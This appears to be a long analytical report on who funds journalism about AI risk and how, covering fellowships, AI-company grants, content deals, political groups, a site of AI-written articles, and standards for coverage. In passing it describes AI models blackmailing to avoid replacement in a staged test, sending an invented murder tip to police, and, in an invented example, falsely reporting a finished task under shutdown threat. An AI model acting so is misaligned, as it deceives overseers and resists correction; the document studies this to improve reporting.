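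The Omidyar Network said that its residents have full editorial independence, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the essay. Crosson said that Tarbell had funded a different article by Sun, an August story about data centers that disclosed the grant. The stipend had also ended by the time the essay ran. Even so, a one-sentence disclosure of the stipend would have helped readers deciding whether to buy the shares that week. Lovely had included such a disclosure in a newsletter, without the support of a large newspaper's standards department. The residency also overlapped with the months in which Sun defended Amodei's sincerity to The Objective. The overlap is relevant to anyone weighing that defense, though it doesn't make the defense insincere.

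The two largest donors to Tarbell have ties to Anthropic too. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor. The current size of Moskovitz's stake is unclear. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X in September that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, but nobody has confirmed the figure. Dossier calls Moskovitz a major shareholder without giving a source.

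Bass used the number to argue that AI warnings fund themselves. In Bass's account, as Anthropic's shares rise, the foundation has more to give to groups that warn about AI, and their warnings make Anthropic's models seem powerful and strict regulation seem necessary. Bass concluded that Tarbell and the evaluator METR both need Anthropic to survive, and so can't judge it independently. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a related charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

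If the foundation does own the shares, the gains would fund its charitable work rather than go to Moskovitz, but its grantees would still benefit when Anthropic does well. If Bass's conclusion were right, Anthropic in particular should get gentle treatment, but METR's October review found the company's case for low risk far from adequate, and the fellows have written stories critical of Anthropic. A frightening article about AI in general could have either a financial motive or an honest one, so articles that could lower Anthropic's share price without affecting its rivals are better evidence of motive.

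The potential conflicts are about to grow. Pollard (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees also expect to become donors, although they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. The new donors' priorities are still unclear, as is the amount that will go to journalism. But a tenth of one percent of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, more than four times what Tarbell has received since it began.

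### Funders with other priorities

Coefficient Giving has also funded journalism that wasn't meant to cover AI risk. In June 2025 it gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left outlet, for coverage of "abundance, progress, and economic growth." The Washington Examiner noted that the outlet later published articles such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies" and a favorable review of a book that warns of human extinction. The staff may have guessed what their donor would like, but they may equally have held those views when they were hired. It is also impossible to tell from three headlines chosen by a critic what share of The Argument's work concerns AI or whether its other articles disagree.

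Another major program, the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability fellowship, starts from nearly the opposite premise. In its September 2026 announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center accused large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives," and called for reporting on AI's "real and current impact." The nine fellows, journalists from five continents, will each receive up to $25,000 over ten months. They plan to investigate the construction of AI's physical infrastructure, government use of models, and surveillance.

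That view is as clear as any Tarbell has published, and the selection argument applies equally to the Pulitzer Center. A reporter who wants to examine whether an advanced model could escape human control would probably do better to apply to Tarbell, and one interested in a data center's effect on a town in Malawi would do better with the Pulitzer Center. The Pulitzer Center also requires each fellow to carry out an "impact plan" for getting the findings to communities and policymakers who might act on them, which is closer to advocacy than a nine-month job on a news desk is.

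The nine Pulitzer fellowships together cost at most $225,000, less than half of Tarbell's grant to "Machine Gods." The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London has hosted Tarbell fellows and employs one of the new Pulitzer fellows, Effie Webb, so its editors may be among the few people who can compare the results of the two kinds of funding.

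## AI companies and their political allies as funders and owners of media

OpenAI has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism, according to Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative nonprofit ProPublica. Tofel counts $25 million in cash, close to the almost $26 million in grants on record for Tarbell, though most of it pays for different things. AI companies also buy content from publishers, and OpenAI owns a talk show. Companies and executives on both sides of the regulation debate fund political groups, and some of that money is much harder for readers to trace than a gift the donor has announced.

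### Gifts for AI tools

OpenAI's money reaches newsrooms mainly through grants from the People-First AI Fund, which is run by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. OpenAI's other main route is giving to the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, two nonprofits that support local news. Tofel has occasionally consulted for both nonprofits and disclosed this. The $25 million excludes several large one-off gifts, so the total is higher. Microsoft and Google have given far less, and Anthropic had made no gifts of this kind by October 2026.

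OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project $5 million in 2023, plus another $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (July 2026) reported a further $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years. The project gave direct grants to 31 newsrooms, which built tools for fundraising, data analysis, translation and civic information.

The Lenfest program, launched in October 2024, has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 news organizations for two years each. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI has added $10 million, half of it in credits. Microsoft matched OpenAI's first contribution but hasn't decided whether to renew. At the Philadelphia Inquirer, one engineer built a chatbot for searching the paper's archive, and newsrooms in Baltimore and Chicago adapted it. Other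 projects have included transcription, monitoring public meetings and finding ways to raise revenue, according to OpenAI Academy's *Webinar*.

Most of this money therefore doesn't pay for stories about AI. An archive chatbot doesn't affect which expert a reporter calls about a system card, whereas Tarbell chooses which reporters are paid to cover AI. OpenAI's gifts could still influence coverage, though less directly. The engineer in each of the 11 Lenfest newsrooms was its first full-time AI employee, and reporters may ask that engineer whether a company's claim is plausible.

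The credits also turn newsrooms into customers. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archival images at about five cents each, for a total of roughly $13,500. Its technology chief, Matt Boggie, said he would rather do such work on the credits "than on my own dime." When the credits run out, a newsroom that relies on the tools will have to pay for them or give them up.

Ben Werdmuller hired two of the Lenfest engineers when he was ProPublica's senior director of technology. He reported no pressure to embrace AI in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026), and wrote that he never felt a need to depart from the "extremely careful approach" that suits such a newsroom. He has since left ProPublica, so he has less reason to please the funder, but he also declined to say how the program had gone.

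The foundation's own grants have fewer conditions. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, including newsrooms, legal aid groups and arts organizations. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. This makes the grants a poor way to win customers, though they could still win goodwill.

Tom Rubin, who oversees intellectual property and content at OpenAI, told Axios that the local news partnerships fit the company's mission and show that its technology can benefit society. But Tofel thinks the company almost certainly regards them as marketing and public relations, which could help it sell products and might soften demands for regulation or taxes. Tofel offers no internal document to prove this.

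Tofel's warnings don't depend on the motive, however. The money matters far more to a newsroom than to OpenAI. By his estimate, the company spent about as much on a single Manhattan congressional primary as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest. He warns publishers not to build their budgets around OpenAI, because Facebook once funded news generously and then stopped. He trusts editors to resist a funder's influence but thinks the temptation to go easy grows with the size of the gift, and he wants recipients to put matching effort into investigating AI companies.

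Tofel worries much less about individuals who have grown rich from AI, because there will be many of them and they will want different things. This reasoning is less reassuring for Tarbell, which has one dominant donor.

### Paying for local reporters

OpenAI pays for reporters at Axios Local, a network of city newsletters. It financed four new markets in 2025 and nine more in 2026. On December 9, Fischer (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds Axios Local expansion to 14 new markets* that the company would pay to start another 14, creating more than 20 reporting jobs. OpenAI will then have helped launch 27 of Axios Local's 57 markets.

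These reporters cover local news, which increasingly includes AI. Eight of the 14 new markets are state capitals, where legislators are writing rules for AI companies. OpenAI will therefore help pay for reporters who may cover bills that would regulate it. Axios consulted OpenAI on the list of cities, but Liz Alesse, who runs Axios Local, said Axios made the final choice. Axios also keeps full editorial control. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Fischer, an Axios reporter, that he had "zero doubt" its journalists would hold the company to account.

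The arrangement gives Axios some protection against dependence on OpenAI, since OpenAI pays the startup costs and Axios has to make each market support itself. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*, an earlier three-year deal gave Axios staff free use of OpenAI's tools and let OpenAI train its models on Axios' free articles. Critics objected that the deal let OpenAI pick winners and losers in local journalism while improving its own reputation. Robert Sanchez, a Colorado journalist who had lived through layoffs and buyouts, saw it as a life raft.

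Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei has called AI "a better editor and a better writer than anyone at the company." If Axios' coverage of AI were unusually favorable, his enthusiasm could explain it as well as the money could. That enthusiasm may also be why Axios wanted the deal.

### Content deals and lawsuits

Publishers get much larger sums from licensing, in which an AI company pays to use their articles in its products or to train its models. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 such deals with all kinds of rights holders as of April 2026. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered news organizations $1 million to $5 million a year. Its deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, ten times the gifts that Tofel counts. News Corp has since signed a deal with Meta for up to $50 million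 a year.

Many publishers sell to one AI company while suing another, as Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) shows. Its partial list of companies includes Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Cohere, a Canadian developer.

| Publisher | Has content deals with | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
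| CNN | Meta, Google | Perplexity |
| The Guardian | OpenAI, Google | Cohere |
| Vox Media, owner of The Verge | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Time | OpenAI, Perplexity | None listed |
| Washington Post | OpenAI, Google | None listed |
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google | None listed |
| Ziff Davis, owner of ZDNet | None listed | OpenAI |

Some newsrooms have ties to both sides of the debate over AI risk. Time and The Verge have hosted Tarbell fellows, and the outlets' owners receive money from OpenAI. Press Gazette lists no content deals for Anthropic, but it does list a lawsuit by Reddit against the company.

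The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis called OpenAI's payments "pure lobbying" and essentially hush money in The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*. His charge was that OpenAI was paying to head off more copyright lawsuits, not that it was buying favorable articles. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes the deal as permission to display News Corp's journalism and use it to improve OpenAI's products.

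No published study appears to link either the deals or the lawsuits to how an outlet covers AI. Editors might be reluctant to offend a customer or eager to embarrass a legal opponent. The deals and lawsuits could also have no effect, because lawyers and executives handle them and reporters may know little about them.

Comparing outlets that have deals with those that don't would be misleading. Vicsek and colleagues found the Wall Street Journal more favorable to AI than the Washington Post before either publisher had signed with OpenAI, so a similar gap today would not be evidence that the deals affected coverage. A fair study would track each outlet's coverage before and after it signed or sued, and compare it with coverage from outlets that did neither during the same period.

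The only hint of whether suing an AI company changes whom a newspaper quotes comes from Barakat's count of New York Times articles. The Times sued OpenAI at the end of 2023, and Barakat's sample begins the following month. Most of the people quoted still worked for technology companies, but there is no count from before the lawsuit to show whether their share fell.

The standard OpenAI applied to the Tarbell fellow's story at NBC News would require an outlet that sells content to OpenAI, or is suing it, to disclose this when covering the company. Axios did so at the end of its July story on OpenAI's gifts.

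### A talk show owned by OpenAI

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a three-hour weekday talk show about technology and business. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and called this independence "foundational to their credibility." The company placed TBPN in its strategy organization, under Lehane. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the purchase, praised the team's "comms and marketing instincts" and planned to use them outside the show.

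TBPN's hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, presented the show's sale to OpenAI as a continuation of their work. "We can say whatever we want because we're live," Coogan told viewers, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't expect them to go easier on the company. OpenAI has been open about owning the show, and a company has little to gain from buying a popular program and making it dull.

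Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology and politics at the University of Washington, said in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that company-owned channels advance "the goals of their owners and sponsors." O'Mara said that OpenAI seemed to want control of the conversation among technology insiders, but that viewers may take the show it bought less seriously if they think it is a publicity vehicle.

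The organization chart gives some support to this reading. The hosts report to Lehane, who is responsible for OpenAI's standing with governments and the public, and whose job could become harder if they broadcast damaging news about the company. They are also supposed to help with OpenAI's communications, which newspapers normally keep separate from reporting the news.

TBPN was profitable, expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the advertising business would wind down after the sale to OpenAI. The show will then depend more on OpenAI, though it may be less beholden to advertisers.

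Friendly coverage of OpenAI since April wouldn't prove that the purchase changed TBPN. The hosts came from startups, not journalism, and already celebrated funding rounds by banging a giant gong. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company and had known him for about 13 years. A better test would use TBPN's archive to check whether executives from rival companies and critics of AI appear as often as they did before the sale, and whether the hosts give a failed safety test at OpenAI as much time as one at Google.

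The show's small but influential audience includes founders, investors and executives. At the time of the sale, the show had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. Mainstream outlets with owners from the technology industry reach many more people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon owns the Washington Post, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce owns Time. Such ownership doesn't guarantee favorable coverage of AI, since Bezos already owned the Post when Vicsek and colleagues found its coverage less enthusiastic than the Journal's.

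### Political groups that buy support

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, an article in Transformer, reported that the PAC had raised at least $50 million from donors including the company Perplexity, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Transformer is an interested party because Tarbell publishes it, but the article relies on election filings and on advertising data from Google and Meta that others can check.

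The super PAC Leading the Future also finances Build American AI, a nonprofit that opposes state-by-state AI rules and doesn't have to name its donors. Filings show that the PAC had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and later nearly a million. By early March 2026 it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online ads asking people to sign up.

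The supporters appear to be mostly real people, but it is unclear what they thought they were supporting. One ad read "Congress must act now," which could attract people who want strict regulation, but the group's website had a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations." Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

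A list like this can affect news coverage even if nobody on it ever calls a legislator. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase used the same method before the 2024 election, when it created the group Stand With Crypto. Transformer argues that the group's membership figures made it hard for reporters to write that few people base their vote on crypto without adding that the group claimed otherwise. Reporters covering Build American AI can avoid this problem by stating how it recruited its supporters as well as how many it has.

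Groups on the other side can also mislead people about their backing. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech." Its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion at the time. Brad Carson, who helps lead the group, dismissed Build American AI's list as "vaporware." A story that quotes Carson on the list should mention Anthropic's money, as one that quotes Build American AI should mention Leading the Future's.

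On the public record, Anthropic is more directly linked to Public First Action than OpenAI is to Leading the Future. Anthropic itself is a donor, while the known money from OpenAI's side came from its president and his wife. The filings therefore don't support calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". OpenAI could have given to Build American AI without the public knowing, but there is no evidence that it did.

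Payments to video creators would be harder to spot than either group's ads. An ad usually identifies the organization behind it, but a paid creator can present a sponsor's argument as a personal opinion. Since readers often miss even labeled advertising, few viewers are likely to recognize an unlabeled political message. The sponsor should be named whether it wants less regulation of AI or more.

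### A news site with an invented reporter

The Wire by Acutus, a website launched on December 29, 2025, described its work as "independent reporting" but named no owner, editors or writers. Tyler Johnston investigated the site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston). He runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies.

The investigation began when a reporter calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen would accept only written answers. Johnston could find no such reporter, and the detection program Pangram classified the email as written entirely by AI. It classified 69% of the site's 94 articles the same way, another 28% as partly written by AI, and only three articles as written by people.

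Detection programs can be wrong, but the site's publicly visible code also suggested that it used AI to produce articles. The code contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Records attached to the articles showed that the typical story went from first correction to last in 44 seconds, and that someone published it about 10 seconds later. The site ran all 94 articles, although its AI reviewer had marked 42 of them as needing revision.

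Real people responded to Acutus, including the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, who wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to speak to a publication by "a number of independent journalists." Other quotations seem to have come from material already on the web or from anonymous Republican strategists.

Johnston makes a good case that software wrote most of the articles, but the evidence about who paid for them is much weaker. Johnston connects Acutus to OpenAI in four steps.

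| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican publicity firm | Novus' president, Patrick Hynes, promoted Acutus articles and appeared in one as a source, and the site's subjects overlap with Novus' clients | Circumstantial |
| Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus lists it as a client | Documented, but not what Novus did for it |
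| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| Leading the Future to OpenAI | Brockman is a major donor, and Johnston writes that Lehane guided its creation | Brockman's money is documented; control by the company is not |

Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Acutus also attacked pharmacy middlemen ten days before President Trump signed a law to rein them in. The drug manufacturers' trade group, a Novus client, had lobbied for the law.

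But the same overlap could also mean that Novus ran the site for its clients in general. Only 14 of the 94 articles (about 15%) concerned AI, and many of the rest favored drug makers, cryptocurrency companies, real estate groups or Republican Senate candidates. If Novus ran the site this way, the AI articles might have been for Targeted Victory, but not necessarily for Leading the Future, because Targeted Victory has other clients. Hynes may also have agreed with the articles' politics, since he often shared messages that matched the super PAC's.

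A conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that Novus ran the site, 60% likely that, if so, Targeted Victory commissioned the AI articles, and 60% likely that, if both are true, it did so for Leading the Future. The chance that all three are true is only about 32%.

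Johnston hedged the accusation that the super PAC used Acutus to push its agenda with "If I'm right." The headline is firmer, stating that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding it." The article documents no payment for any story and doesn't identify the AI model Acutus used. It includes no response from OpenAI, Leading the Future, Targeted Victory or Novus, and doesn't mention asking for one.

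Johnston also has an interest in the outcome. Johnston runs a group that campaigns on AI companies, and believes that the same political network operated an anonymous account that attacked Johnston personally. The article doesn't name the Midas Project's funders, and one commenter who praised the investigation thought Johnston should have disclosed them. Johnston could still have read the website's code correctly despite being a critic of OpenAI, and readers could inspect most of this evidence for themselves.

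Payment records could settle the question of funding, but the public ones may not be detailed enough. A super PAC has to report whom it pays, but its consultants generally don't have to report whom they hire. Filings might therefore show that Leading the Future paid Targeted Victory without showing whether any of that money reached Novus or Acutus.

Acutus seems to have had very few readers. It offered its stories free to other publishers and invited AI companies' software to collect them. Its claims could therefore have spread without its name, though Johnston does not report any newspaper reprinting its stories. It may have had more effect on the people it contacted. When it criticized John Sherman, a podcaster who warns about AI, it wrote to the listed clients of his separate video business to ask whether they would keep working with him.

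## Standards proposed for reporting on disputed AI risks

Journalists have no shared code for covering AI risk. In May 2026, The Objective found that journalism organizations had no consistent standards for covering or using generative AI, so reporters were working out their own. Newsrooms that want rules can borrow from nonprofit outlets' donor policies and from checklists for technology reporters.

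Newsrooms need both the donor policies, which address funding, and the checklists, which address claims. A reporter can disclose every grant and still describe a staged test as a real event, or can summarize a system card accurately without mentioning that an investor in the company pays the reporter's salary.

### Rules about money

The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) is a network of 500 newsrooms. Under INN's *Membership Standards*, members generally name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and limit anonymous gifts to 15% of revenue. INN also looks for grant agreements that deny donors any say in "what news is covered or how it is reported."

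INN's model policy adds a ban on previewing stories. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* states, "We will cede no right of review or influence of editorial content." But another version of the model, Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, says the newsroom "may consider donations to support the coverage of particular topics." The firewall therefore still allows donors to influence which topics are covered, which is what Tarbell's critics worry about most.

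INN itself doubts that firewalls are enough, because the public can't tell whether one "truly blocks influence," and it puts more trust in disclosure. But a list of donors on a website is little help to someone reading a single article. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, had a rule for individual stories in its *Gift Acceptance Policy*: "We disclose the funding relationship when a funder is mentioned in a story."

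Read literally, even this rule would not have covered the omission at NBC News, because the Future of Life Institute had given its money to Tarbell, not to NBC. Tofel's advice would cover it: "Don't limit the disclosure to an intermediary source through which the money passed." He was writing about AI tools that newsrooms build with AI companies' money, but the same reasoning applies to a reporter's salary.

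Tofel's rule needs a limit, since Tarbell has at least 11 donors on record, too many to name in every article. A workable version would require each article to name the intermediary's largest donor, plus any other donor that the story mentions or that stands to gain from it.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, has a broader rule in its *Editorial Standards and Practices*: "Any reasonably perceived conflict should be disclosed in a story." This would probably have covered Jasmine Sun's earlier stipend from an Anthropic shareholder, which a rule about current funders would miss. But an editor still has to notice the conflict and decide that it is reasonable to see it as one.

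For-profit newsrooms are less likely than nonprofit ones to have a written policy on disclosing funders. *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), cites a 2023 survey in which 68% of 293 nonprofit news operations had such a policy, while 72% of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants did not. Tarbell has placed fellows at for-profit outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. The survey also found four outlets whose funders "usually" or "always" saw work before publication, a practice that INN's model policy forbids.

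Some rules for separating funders from reporters don't work for fellowships. The Center for Public Integrity told funders' representatives not to contact reporters directly, but Tarbell trains its fellows for three months before they start work. A newsroom that hosts a fellow can stop Tarbell from editing stories, but it can't keep the fellow and the funder apart, so disclosure matters more.

### Turning money down

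A newsroom can also refuse the money. In 2013, the New York public television station WNET took $3.5 million from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation for a series on public pensions. John Arnold had previously been involved in pension reform, and PBS didn't tell viewers about the grant. WNET said the foundation had never tried to direct its reporting, but the station returned the money less than three months after the series began. Under PBS's guidelines, producers should avoid even the appearance that funders have influenced a program.

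The Badger Project, an investigative newsroom in Wisconsin, won't accept a donation from anyone who "could be considered a conflict of interest," according to its *Guiding principles for our nonprofit newsroom*. It also reviews gifts for coverage of a particular beat, "especially if funders have an interest in related policy outcomes." OpenAI and Coefficient Giving both have such an interest in AI policy.

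Tofel has long resisted calls to vet donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that if a newsroom bans some donors, people will doubt that it can cover the banned donors fairly, and may think it endorses the donors it accepts. ProPublica never received money from the Koch family's interests while he ran its business side, but he would have taken it.

Tofel objects to judging a donor's character, while the Badger Project is mostly concerned with whether the donor has a stake in the coverage. A newsroom could address both concerns by accepting general support from almost anyone and being much stricter about money reserved for a subject in which the donor has an interest. INN similarly recommends that anonymous gifts go to general support.

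The Texas Tribune gave up $50,000 because the donor wanted to stay anonymous. Refusing money for AI coverage could mean going without a reporter, since the people most willing to pay for coverage of AI risk tend to be those who already have a view about it. The American Press Institute recommends writing the policy first and making it "the starting point of any interaction with funders," which at least means that newsrooms don't have to come up with a principle after money has been offered.

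### Rules about claims

The most detailed rules for judging claims come from two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022). *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* covers misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated claims, reliance on self-interested sources and failure to mention limitations. The two had analyzed more than 50 stories from five publications, including the New York Times and CNN, according to their blog, AI Snake Oil.

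Several of the pitfalls apply directly to AI risk, including "Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties" and "Repeating or re-using PR terms and statements." The second is among the six most frequent, according to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. The checklist also warns against reporting performance numbers without caveats, and the same article gives an example. The health software company Epic had an algorithm for detecting sepsis, with accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When investigators checked nearly 30,000 hospital patients, it scored 0.63.

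Kapoor and Narayanan published their list two months before ChatGPT appeared, and parts of it are out of date. The first pitfall is describing AI systems as "taking actions independent of human supervision," which is now sometimes accurate, as when Claude made up a murder tip and sent it to the police. They also criticized a 2021 New York Times article for predicting, without evidence, that chatbots "will eventually become truly conversational." Chatbots soon did, but the criticism was still fair because the article gave readers no reason to believe the prediction. However, a reporter who assumes that unsupported predictions are false will dismiss some correct warnings.

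The list also rests on the assumption that self-interested sources are too optimistic. AI companies now publicize dangers as well as benefits, and safety groups run frightening tests of their own. To be fair to both sides, reporters should treat the researchers who run such tests as interested parties, whether they work for a company or a nonprofit.

The Associated Press added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook in August 2023. Garance Burke, who led the work, said in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023) that coverage was in a "hype cycle," or what others might call a "doom cycle." Burke wants reporters to ask how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. Burke also wants them to talk to auditors, academics, regulators and people who have worked at the companies, and to run their own tests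 where they can.

When the interviewer asked how to avoid alarmist coverage, Burke recommended the same basic questions. They are good questions, but several assume that the product is in use. If a company withholds a model, nobody outside the company can test it or say how well it performs.

The 2018 Reuters Institute study of British coverage led to similar advice. Its lead author, Scott Brennen, told reporters to avoid "'canned' quotes from press releases or quotes from other news articles," according to *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. He also wanted them to ask which of a system's abilities exist now and which are still hypothetical. In health news, though, a new quotation made little difference unless it came from an independent expert.

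In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises scientists who study language AI to explain in interviews what they mean by words such as "predict" and "reason," and to use a plainer word where one exists. The same advice should apply to "deceive," which many people will take to mean that the model had a motive. Wilson also notes that money can distort research, but doesn't advise scientists to tell reporters who funds them, so reporters have to ask.

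### Covering AI and using it

Most newsroom rules about AI cover its use in producing the news. Wired, for example, has said it won't publish text written or edited by AI. The Center for Investigative Reporting's AI policy covers the center's own use of AI but not how to judge an AI company's claims.

Hilke Schellmann, Kapoor and Ari Sen wrote the guide *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* for CJR. In it, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane complains that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said," as quoted by Princeton CITP. The handbook *Reporting Artificial Intelligence* reprints the eighteen pitfalls and has a module on malicious uses. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* covers both using AI and reporting on it, and is also meant for publicists and researchers.

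In October 2026, 93% of voting members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved the first revision in 12 years to its code of ethics, the best-known American code for journalists. SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) lists AI, verification and openness about sources among the subjects of the revision.

The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly about newsrooms' own use of AI. Chris Roberts, who helped lead the revision, told the Associated Press that they had considered how AI is "used and sometimes misused by news organizations" (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*). The August draft left out the term "AI" so that the text wouldn't date, according to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). The draft held journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology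 used."

The Society of Professional Journalists' older, general rules already covered much of what goes wrong in stories about AI risk. The 2014 version, posted as the society's *Code* (2024), said readers should get "as much information as possible to judge the reliability and motivations of sources" and told journalists "not to misrepresent or oversimplify in promoting, previewing or summarizing a story." The second rule was in place when headline writers left out that the person Claude blackmailed was fictional. The code is voluntary, and busy journalists could ignore a better-worded version just as easily.

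### When equal time misleads

Reporters often give each side of a dispute about the same space. This misleads readers when nearly all the evidence is on one side, as it did for years in coverage of climate change. Extreme AI risk is harder to cover. Wilson cites scholars who consider language models a threat to humanity's existence and others who question whether human-level AI is plausible, or even a meaningful idea. No measurement available today can settle that disagreement, so leaving out either group would also mislead readers.

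It helps to separate test results from forecasts when covering the claim that AI might blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Reporters can check the test record to see whether Claude Opus 4 wrote such threats in a staged test, so a story doesn't need a critic to balance that point. It is less certain whether the model would do the same in a real office, and readers need to know how artificial the test was. The claim that some later model could escape human control is a forecast, so a story about it should include serious disagreement.

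If a news story doesn't separate test results from predictions, readers may take a result as evidence for a prediction it doesn't support. A scientist who ran the blackmail test knows more than anyone about what the model wrote, but may be no better than other experts at predicting the next 20 years. The same applies to reassuring results, because a model that shows no dangerous behavior in a company's tests may still be unsafe.

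This method is quick enough to use on deadline, but a reporter can't use it to decide how much space each forecast deserves. A survey of researchers can help by showing how common a view is, though its results need careful reporting. Suppose that ten researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Six say 1%, two say 10% and two say 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the average is 14.6%. A reporter could accurately write that the typical researcher sees little danger, or that researchers put the risk at about one in seven, but either headline would hide the disagreement. It would be better to report that most of the researchers said 1% and a fifth said 60%.

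A survey also can't show who is right. Worried researchers may be more likely to respond, or less likely if their employers discourage them from responding. People who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Many respondents may have read the same few papers, so their judgments may not be independent.

Reporters can ask each expert for a probability and the reasons behind it. One expert may call a 5% chance of catastrophe "a serious risk" while another calls it "unlikely," so two people who agree appear to be opponents. Reporting the probabilities would show that they agree, provided both mean the same outcome by the same date, but readers may mistake a guess for a measurement.

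The reasons are more useful than the number because other people can examine them. For example, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but gave different reasons. A survey that collected only numbers would not have shown this difference.

In most stories about extreme risk, a reporter could summarize the range of opinion in a sentence, then explain the best argument from each of two or three experts and what each has at stake. Reporters also need to be careful with labels. Kapoor and Narayanan object to stories that present experts on AI's limitations as "skeptics" who can't see its potential. Calling people who warn about catastrophe "doomers" has the same effect, since readers learn what kind of person is speaking before they hear the argument.

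### One opening, rewritten

Suppose that an invented company, Norvale AI, announces that its new model deceived testers. A hurried reporter might begin like this:

> Artificial intelligence has learned to lie to its creators. Norvale AI revealed on Tuesday that its most powerful model yet deceived the company's own testers to avoid being shut down, a chilling sign that humans may be losing control. "We were stunned," said Norvale's chief scientist. Experts called for urgent action.

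With the rules above, and a few days' notice, the story could open this way instead:

> In 12 of 100 staged trials, an unreleased AI model falsely told testers that it had finished a task, its maker, Norvale AI, said Tuesday. The testers had threatened to shut the model down if it failed, and had secretly deleted a file it needed. In 100 trials without the threat, it made the false claim three times. Norvale designed, ran and graded the test. It published its instructions and the 12 transcripts, but outsiders can't repeat the test without the model. Lena Ortiz, a computer scientist who read the transcripts for this newspaper, said they show that the model made false reports but don't show whether it would do so in ordinary use. The Alder Foundation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, funds Ortiz's laboratory. It is also the largest donor to the Harbor Fellowship, which pays this reporter's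 salary.

The new version describes what the model did instead of what it "learned." If Norvale had also published the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning included a plan to mislead the testers, the reporter could fairly use the word "deceived" and describe that evidence.

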